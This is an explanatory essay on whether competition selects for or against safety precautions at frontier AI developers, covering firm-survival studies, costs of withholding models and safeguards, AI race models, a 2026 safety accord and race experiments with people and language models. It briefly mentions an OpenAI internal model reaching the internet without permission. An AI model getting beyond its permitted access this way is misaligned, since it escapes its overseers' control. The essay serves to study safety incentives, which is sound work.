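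Partial protection from competition is more common than monopoly. Syverson (2004) gives the example of manufactured ice, which is so expensive to transport that an efficient plant cannot take customers from a less efficient one that is far enough away. Product differences offer similar protection, since a producer with high costs can do well if some buyers particularly want what it makes. Developers can deliver an AI model anywhere at almost no cost, so distance won't protect them, but offering a model that suits hospitals or banks unusually well might.

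Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, models the opposite extreme, in which firms enter an industry one after another without checking whether they can make money. Each picks an output at random, never changes it and leaves when its accumulated profits turn negative. Although no firm tries to maximise profit, the only survivors are those that happened to choose the most profitable output and also had the best technology and market conditions. Luo gets this result when each firm is tiny compared with the market, entry is cheap and the process has run long enough.

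### How well profit predicts growth and survival

If markets select strongly, profitable firms should grow noticeably faster than others. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2009) looked for this pattern in Italian and French manufacturing between 1989 and 2004. More productive firms were persistently more profitable, but neither productivity nor profitability had much connection with growth. The paper attributes this to firms' "large degrees of behavioural freedom". A profitable company can expand, but its managers may prefer to use the money differently.

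Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) report in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* that productivity accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the differences in growth in that Italian and French data. They then studied about 36,000 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States with a method better suited to lasting differences between firms. The link between productivity and growth was still weak in all four countries, though somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

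Young companies may be a better comparison for AI developers. In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) followed a sample of American firms founded in 2004 through their first eight years. They estimated how much of the variation in growth and survival could be explained by profitability (return on sales) and how much by productivity (output per worker).

| Outcome and group of firms | Share explained by profitability | Share explained by productivity |
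|---|---|---|
| Survival, all firms | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Growth, all firms | 1.5% | 19% |
| Growth, high-tech sectors | 0.6% | 11% |
| Growth, other sectors | 1.4% | 20% |
| Growth, concentrated sectors | 0.4% | 17% |
| Growth, less concentrated sectors | 2.0% | 20% |

Profitability explains almost nothing, and both measures explain less in the two kinds of sector that most resemble frontier AI. About 93% of firms in the least productive fifth were still in business a year later, compared with about 95% in the most productive fifth. One explanation that Dosi and colleagues consider for the high-tech result is that credit keeps innovative firms alive until their products reach the market. They also found signs that selection became stricter as the firms aged. In 2004, 17% of the firms that closed came from the most productive fifth, but by 2010 under 4% did.

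These figures are correlations, and most of the firms were nothing like an AI developer. The measures are also imperfect. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, by Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, studied industries with separate data on prices and physical quantities. It found that efficient producers tend to charge less, so revenue-based measures of efficiency hide part of their advantage. Studies that used such measures had understated how much both efficiency and customer demand affect survival.

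A cause can also explain little of each year's growth and still determine the eventual outcome, because luck tends to average out while a lasting advantage accumulates. Among the manufacturers in the four-country study, the standard deviation of growth within a sector ranged from about 20% in France to 40% in Britain. Suppose luck makes growth vary with a standard deviation of 30% a year in an industry where half the developers are cautious and would otherwise grow by 80% a year, while the rest would grow by 100%. Precaution would explain only about 3% of the yearly variation in growth, and the gap it opens between two developers would take roughly sixteen years to match the gap that luck typically opens. The weak correlations therefore suggest that selection is slow, but they don't prove that it is harmless.

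### Applying the results to AI developers

Frontier AI meets hardly any of Luo's conditions. There are few developers, each is large compared with the market, and starting a new one takes billions of dollars. Developers also began selling their models far fewer than sixteen years ago. One research breakthrough or one badly timed purchase of chips could easily affect a developer's position more than all its spending on precaution.

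AI developers' products also keep changing. Nelson and Winter, quoted by Blume and Easley, warned that the ranking of business rules by profitability "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions". For example, a strict limit on what a model will do may lose sales while people mostly use the model to draft text, but win sales once businesses let the model move money. If the ranking reverses every few years, selection has little time to eliminate any firm before the next reversal. A cautious developer benefits only if it can stay in business until the market turns in its favour.

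Weak selection gives developers room to choose caution, but it doesn't push them towards it. Patient owners help a cautious company survive low returns, but they also help a reckless one that sells at a loss to gain users. A developer with unusually good technology can spend its surplus on safety research or on building the next model sooner. The industry's level of caution then depends more on what founders and investors want, and on what they fear their rivals will do.

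Outside funding is, however, biased against precautions that protect only the public, because investors, like customers, bear almost none of the harm that a catastrophe does to strangers. An investor who forecast perfectly and cared only about returns would not fund such a precaution or value a developer less for omitting it. A capital market that never made mistakes could therefore be worse for public safety than the real one. These precautions need investors who overestimate what the precautions are worth commercially or who knowingly accept a lower return. The second group may be entirely rational, but their share of the world's wealth will tend to shrink unless they save more than other investors.

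### Catastrophes leave nobody to select

Every model above assumes that firms fail one at a time. When Dutta and Radner's profit maximiser goes bankrupt, other firms carry on, and the mix of survivors changes. Selection works through many such failures, each of which must hurt the failing firm more than its rivals.

If a careless developer's model caused a disaster large enough to destroy the whole industry, or everyone, it would destroy the careful developers too. In the replicator equation, a loss that hits every firm equally lowers each firm's growth rate and the industry's average by the same amount, so no market share moves to the careful firms.

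Until a disaster happens, carelessness looks like good business. Suppose careless developers create a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that nobody survives. There is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. In the earlier example of two developers, ten years were enough to cut the cautious company's share almost in half. Anyone who studied the industry at that point would find that the careless company had done better and had never had a serious accident. Nobody could observe the other outcome, because the catastrophe would leave no survivors. Markets could select against this risk only if there were many separate civilisations, each with its own AI industry.

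Smaller disasters can cause a milder version of the problem. Selection favours caution after an accident only if governments and customers can distinguish between developers. If one developer's accident led governments to shut down every frontier developer, or frightened customers away from AI altogether, the careful companies would lose as much as the one responsible.

Near misses could supply some of the missing trials. When OpenAI's internal model reached the internet without permission, for example, customers and investors had a reason to move their money before anything worse happened. But they can act only on near misses they hear about, and a company that expects to lose business by reporting them has a reason not to.

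## What precaution costs an AI developer

The argument that markets select against caution holds only if c, the growth a developer loses through precaution, is large. Nobody has measured c for a whole company. But developers have given up things for safety, such as a launch date, a group of customers or a skill, and some of these losses have been quantified. Those losses range from almost nothing to the lead in a market.

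### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude. Dario Amodei decided to keep testing it internally rather than release it. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment across the technology industry. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME, says the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars.

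Anthropic held Claude back because Amodei feared that releasing it would start an arms race. Once ChatGPT had started one anyway, he saw no more reason to wait, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. He thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months. But he later told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", NDTV reports.

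OpenAI won the consumer market. In late 2025 it had 800 million weekly users, while press accounts gave Claude tens of millions of individual users, according to Kahn. It is unclear how much of that gap resulted from the decision to hold Claude back in 2022. Anthropic, with 50 people, might not have coped with a product as popular as ChatGPT. Claude also came out more than three months after ChatGPT, when Amodei's reason for holding it back no longer applied, so some of the delay probably had other causes. And Amodei has some interest in describing the sacrifice as large, because that supports Anthropic's reputation for caution.

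That reputation was a benefit of the delay. Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community took the decision as a sign that Anthropic would put safety before money. The company also kept growing after it lost the consumer lead. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at $30 billion a year, compared with the $25 billion that OpenAI had reported in February, though the two companies calculate the figure differently.

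### What Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access for defensive security work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

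Nine weeks later the company released Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model. Fable 5 routes requests that touch on certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it missed in those nine weeks. The company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and the nine weeks made up about 70% of that quarter. If a general release would have raised sales by 10%, the restriction cost Anthropic about $800 million in sales.

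The real loss may have been much smaller. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that Anthropic probably lacked the chips to offer such a large model to everyone. If paying customers were already using its chips, selling Mythos would have meant selling less of something else. The terms of the June release fit this explanation. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic expected high demand, gave subscribers access in stages and planned to move them to credits after two weeks. Anthropic also priced Fable 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% below the rate for Mythos Preview, which may mean the model had become cheaper to run.

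The bigger loss was probably time, since Amodei thought the restriction had used up a good part of Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic could presumably still use Mythos for its own research, so its lead in developing models may have shrunk less than its lead in the models on sale.

In return, the restriction seems to have impressed some buyers of security software. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Whether this goodwill leads to sales depends on what business customers value in a supplier.

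Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares has a motive to end an expensive precaution. But Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on better safeguards, and by June it had built some, so either the share sale or the new safeguards could explain the timing.

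### What safeguards take from a model

Fable 5's safeguards triggered a handoff in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to early data reported by Quartz. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so those sessions included some legitimate science and security work.

Two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, allow a direct measurement of how much safeguards reduce performance. They are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a difference of 0.7 points due to the safeguards. Anthropic lists only the Mythos scores for hacking and protein design. Fable's users presumably lose far more on those subjects, because the safeguards cover them.

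Biologists and security staff can apply for the less restricted model, which recovers some of the lost sales. But by default, anyone who uses Mythos must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse, and some customers won't let a supplier keep any data. Anthropic is building a system that would run the same checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI could not rely on filters of this kind. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. Moonshot can't screen what those users ask or recall the model later, so any lasting precaution has to be built in during training.

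*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced the skill to security material in the training text and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on writing working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material and exercises solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version.

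Kimi's failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The removal also put Kimi behind an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A customer who wants a downloadable model for writing attacks now has a reason to choose DeepSeek.

Kimi's general performance shows no obvious damage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi scored 55 on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, compared with a median of 27 for comparable models. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. By December the best closed models led Kimi by 11 to 12 points on that index, according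 to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but that gap opened after the launch, so it is weak evidence about what Moonshot had left out of training.

These scores compare Kimi with its rivals. Only a comparison with the version that kept the security material would show exactly how much the removal reduced Kimi's general ability. Kimi also had far more training than its predecessor, K3, and the gains from that training could hide a small loss.

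Moonshot may have given up little partly because the precaution did so little. A model that solves 81% of such tasks is still good at hacking, and K3 had solved only 33.3%. Moonshot said it only wanted to keep an open model from extending what the best AI systems could do in hacking. It might have had to give up much more to get back to K3's level, because hacking draws on general programming skill. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning, which many customers pay for.

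### Staff and computing power

AI developers publish little about how much they spend on safety. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which pledged in July 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share of the company's total computing power would have shrunk as it bought more chips.

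Figures for staff are just as limited. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained. OpenAI had well over a thousand employees, so even 30 people were less than 3% of its staff. The count excludes people who worked on everyday misuse of ChatGPT.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. A developer that spent a third of its research budget on this work while its rivals spent 3% would have noticeably less money for other research. At the spending levels that OpenAI's staff numbers suggest, dropping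 safety work altogether would free very little money for anything else.

Running safeguards also uses computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested AI models that screen users' requests and a chatbot's answers for dangerous content. The screening raised the computing power needed to answer requests by 23.7%, and the chatbot refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests. A developer that screened everything this way could answer about a fifth fewer requests with the same chips, so it has good reason to look for screening that uses less computing power.

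By comparison, the $100 million of free use that Anthropic promised to Mythos partners was a small expense. The full amount is less than 2% of the $5.6 billion the company spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, and the free use probably cost Anthropic less than its stated value to provide.

### Precautions that improve the product

The "alignment tax" is the usefulness that a model loses when its developer trains it to behave well. In the best-known early case the tax was negative overall, meaning that the training made the model more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to make GPT-3 more helpful, truthful and harmless. They hired people to write good answers to users' requests and to rank the model's answers. They then trained a second model to predict the rankings, and trained GPT-3 to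 produce answers that the second model would score highly.

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further with human feedback. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests, such as translating French into English, but mixing some of the original training text into the new training removed most of that loss. For the largest model, the feedback stage took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later in 2022, used the same method.

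The method succeeded commercially because it taught the model to do what its user wanted, which customers still pay for. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and rarely make things up. Similarly, the share of false claims in Kimi K3.1 Pro's answers fell from 23.4% to 8.3% on Moonshot's own stress test, while its programming scores rose. Extra training probably contributed to both improvements, so the figures don't show that accuracy made the model a better programmer, but Moonshot evidently didn't have to choose between accuracy and programming ability.

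Training a model to refuse its user, by contrast, does seem to weaken its reasoning. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained open reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at reasoning. The damage was much greater when the training examples were curt refusals than when they included a chain of reasoning, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on how the developer trains refusals. A large developer has more ways to limit the damage than Huang's team tried, such as adding more reasoning practice afterwards or leaving refusals to a separate filter, as Anthropic partly does with Fable.

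### Which costs selection can act on

The table sorts these precautions by their apparent effect on a developer's business.

| Effect on the developer | Precautions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They pay for themselves | Training on human feedback; reducing false answers | People preferred InstructGPT to a model over a hundred times larger |
| They cost little | Filters on a few dangerous topics; leaving hacking material out of training; a small safety staff | Filters changed under 5% of Fable 5 sessions and took 0.7 points off a science score; Kimi lost 9.5 points on a hacking test, with no obvious general loss |
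| They cost market position | Holding back a finished model; delaying training; giving safety a large share of computing power | Anthropic probably lost the consumer lead in 2022 and part of a lead of several months in 2026 |

The same precaution can cost one developer more than another. A filter on biology costs a company little if most of its customers are programmers, but it could ruin one that sells mainly to biologists.

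Selection favours precautions that help a company grow on balance, and a precaution that slows growth only slightly barely affects market share. Suppose a precaution takes half a percentage point off the annual growth of a company that would otherwise double every year. If that company starts with half of a two-company market, it still has 49.4% after ten years, and ordinary luck would have a larger effect. But small reductions can add up. Forty of these precautions would slow growth by 20 points, the same gap that left the cautious company with 26% of the market in the earlier example.

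Delays can cost much more, especially if the company repeats them. If sales stand still during a single six-week delay and then double every year as before, the company ends up about 8% smaller than it would have been. Its market share falls from 50% to 48% and stays there. If it delays by six weeks every year, it grows by about 85% a year instead of 100%, and its share falls to 31% after ten years. The assumption that sales stand still is pessimistic, since Anthropic's kept growing while it withheld Mythos. But the calculation leaves out customers who stay with the first product they tried, as many ChatGPT users may have done. Where customers behave this way, even one delay could do lasting damage.

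The selection argument is therefore strong only for precautions that weaken a developer's market position, and those mostly protect people who aren't its customers. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it protected everyone who uses an operating system or a web browser, most of whom would never have bought the model.

Developers can sometimes replace a precaution that loses them a lot of business with one that loses them little. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public entirely, and by June it was diverting requests in fewer than one session in twenty. The nine weeks gave it time to build filters that made the full restriction unnecessary for most users. How much business a developer loses by waiting also depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI similarly limited access to its own models with strong hacking skills, so Anthropic probably lost fewer customers.

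## How rivals' speed changes a cautious firm's choices

A developer that delays loses business, and the delay may do little good if a rival builds the dangerous AI system instead. So even a developer that fears a catastrophe has a reason to take fewer precautions when it expects others to hurry. Economists have built several models of this race, and in all of them competition can make developers go faster than they would like. The models differ on whether one careful developer can slow the rest.

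*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential model of this problem. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they dislike a rival winning. It also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that learns a rival is close has more reason to cut corners.

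### Racing for something that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, but it delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

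When more than a certain number of firms are competing, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In a hypothetical example, two firms each have a business worth $1 trillion. The firm that builds AGI first gains $400 billion if it goes well, but there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that destroys both businesses, so the winner loses $300 billion on average. A firm that quits loses $500 billion on average because its rival builds AGI anyway, while a firm that stays in with an even chance of winning loses $400 billion on average. Both firms therefore stay in, although each would be better off if neither built AGI.

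The example assumes that quitting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. If the remaining firm, once alone, took enough extra care to bring the risk below 40%, quitting would be the better choice. A cautious founder who says "somebody else will build it anyway" is predicting how rivals would respond, and could be wrong.

In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan applies similar reasoning to governments. He tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AGI even as they acknowledge that it could fail catastrophically.

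Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about commitments. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will spend more on safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. Unlike Dario Amodei's race to the top, this doesn't require rivals to admire or copy the careful firm's practices, only to believe that they face a slower competitor.

For the same reason, firms have a selfish motive to ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone lets a firm spend more on safety without falling behind, so a chief executive who calls for one may be sincere, self-interested or both.

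### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026) is less hopeful about what one developer can achieve in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI models more capable. They always devote 5% to safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

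A catastrophe at any of the three developers ruins them all. Otherwise each keeps its business, and one also wins market leadership, which is worth three times as much as one business. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning leadership against a rival by 2.5, but coming first doesn't guarantee it.

Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If a common rule made all three developers wait together, a month's delay would cost them only the discount on later profits, r, which is 0.25%. A developer deciding for itself demands a reduction of

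N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). The result is about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. The first part, 0.75%, is larger than r because each developer ignores what its own risk-taking could cost the other two. The second part, 7.5%, comes from the fear of losing the prize.

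Racing developers use half of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that maximises their joint profits, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

These figures are calibrated to a scenario and don't estimate what real companies will do. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model's result of 69 months depends on those inputs and on the assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing while capability research almost stops. If the common rule could delay completion by no more than a year, the best available rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

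The number of developers also matters. With two, the race takes about 28 months and carries a 53% risk. With four, developers put as much computing power as they can into research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% risk.

Gan also calculates what happens if only one of the three developers holds back and the other two choose the research share that suits them best. If none holds back, all three spend 50% on research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

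| Cautious developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one developer holds back | Chance if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit that one developer achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one developer's restraint still cuts the risk by 18 percentage points, mostly because the developer's own work becomes safer. The rivals' slowing down accounts for only about 4 of those points, since the risk would have been about 61% if they had stayed at 50%.

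Under Gan's formulas, the cautious developer's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting its better chance of surviving, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. A company that cared only about its own payoff would not volunteer to be cautious, and one that volunteered for everyone else's sake would hand market leadership to a less careful company.

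### Why the models disagree about restraint

In both models, rivals slow down when one developer makes a large commitment. How much this improves safety differs, partly because developers use the resources they take away from speed differently. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model those resources go into safety, so a rival under less pressure also becomes safer directly. In Gan's model they go to customers, and safety improves only because there is more time. Every developer in Gan's model also runs its own dangerous project, so two of the three projects continue at considerable speed whatever the cautious developer does.

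When one developer drops back, its rivals become more likely to win. They then have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But the contest between those still in front is also closer, so a small lead is worth more, and that encourages them to speed up. In Gan's model, a one-month lead raises a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points when three are level, and by about 1.9 points when only two are.

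When one developer holds back, its rivals have a better chance at the prize. If the winner takes nearly everything, that better chance gives rivals much more to lose in a catastrophe, so they slow down. If the losers keep valuable businesses, it adds little to what a catastrophe would destroy, so rivals may speed up. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize divided by the value of one developer's business is more than N × (N − 2), where N is the number of developers. With two developers, this is always true. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the business, and with five, more than fifteen times.

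Gan's main scenario has three developers and a prize worth exactly three times the business, so a small step by one developer produces no response. Gan's rivals would slow down too if being first were enormously valuable, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. The optimistic result is therefore most plausible when there are only a few developers and second place is worth little. Today's AI market fits those conditions only partly, since Anthropic built a very large business after OpenAI had won most of the consumers.

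Both results also require rivals to believe the commitment. A developer that can resume at full speed next month, or that may be training a stronger model in private, gives its rivals little reason to relax.

### When each firm can answer the other

In these models, each firm settles on a policy and sticks to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms change speed at any moment in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of it. Once either firm's technology does, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge.

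Whether the two firms race depends on how the risk compares with the profit growth they give up by slowing down. If both slow down, each gives up (1 − g) × (α − β). If one slows down alone, it gives up more, (1 − g) × α, because its rival keeps improving. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α is how fast profit grows with the firm's own capability, and β is how fast profit shrinks as the rival improves.

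When the risk is below the first amount, restraint cannot last because either firm would gain by racing. When it is above the second amount, a firm will slow down at least briefly even against a rival that never stops, so endless racing by both is not stable. Between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples falls in this middle range. If two tied firms both pace themselves, each is about 16% better off than if both race. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival is certain to race, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again than by racing all along. A firm could therefore sincerely prefer that the whole industry go slower and still be right to race, and its rival could be in the same position.

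More danger makes cooperation easier in this model, because each firm has more of its own money at stake. Patience and faster safety research also help. The firms count only their lost profits, which is worrying when a risk is small for them but large for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society.

In the version where firms pace, the leader waits while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. Anthropic's revised safety framework is similar, since its pauses no longer apply if the company believes it isn't in the lead. Such a rule works only if companies can tell who is ahead, because none of them will wait if each thinks it is behind.

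Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that see a rival's new model only after a delay, when the rival releases it. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival finds out and responds. In part of the middle range, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. Anthropic, for example, had its Mythos-class models for about two months before it announced them.

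This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information about rivals adds to the danger. But the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut safety further. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use what they learn to check that a rival is keeping to an agreement.

### An agreement that leaves speed alone

AI companies did reach a joint agreement in 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

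- controls inside each company that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and adds no new regulatory requirements, although according to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. OpenAI launched a large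 set of more independent AI products the same day, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed and no penalties, so each developer gains as much from hurrying as it did before. If every developer in Gan's model raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk would still fall from 75% to about 54%. But the developers would also respond to the lower risk by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

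That calculation shows what extra safety spending could do, but the model doesn't cover how well audits work. Audits might help in a way Gan leaves out. If developers shared audit results about their unreleased models, each would find out sooner when a rival was pulling ahead, and Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that this would make restraint easier to keep up. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord doesn't require them to publish what the auditors find.

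Competitors that agree to a common speed limit may face questions under competition law, and a company that secretly broke the agreement would gain a head start on those that kept it. Gan's other remedy is for all developers to publish their capability findings immediately, so that nobody can get ahead. But developers would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

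### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually choose. Participants played in pairs, and each player chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending each round.

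In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), unsafe choices earned at least 2 points a round and safe ones at most 1. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The player who finished behind kept the points from each round and faced no setback.

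The data didn't support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, so those findings are exploratory.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

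Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). At that rate, a player who chose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113), and being ahead did not have the same effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe.

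A player's position is hard to separate from their habits. An unsafe choice gains half a step more than a safe one, so a player one step behind has made exactly two fewer unsafe choices than the opponent. Giving some players a random head start would separate the two more cleanly.

The rules, rather than fear of falling behind, may explain some of the effect. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had little to fear from choosing Unsafe. A company close to failure can be in a similar position, since it has little left to lose in a lawsuit.

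Pham and colleagues report that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This is unsurprising when unsafe choices are faster, but it means that a market that kept only the winners would have kept the less careful players.

### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers from the human experiment, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time, and its Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time.

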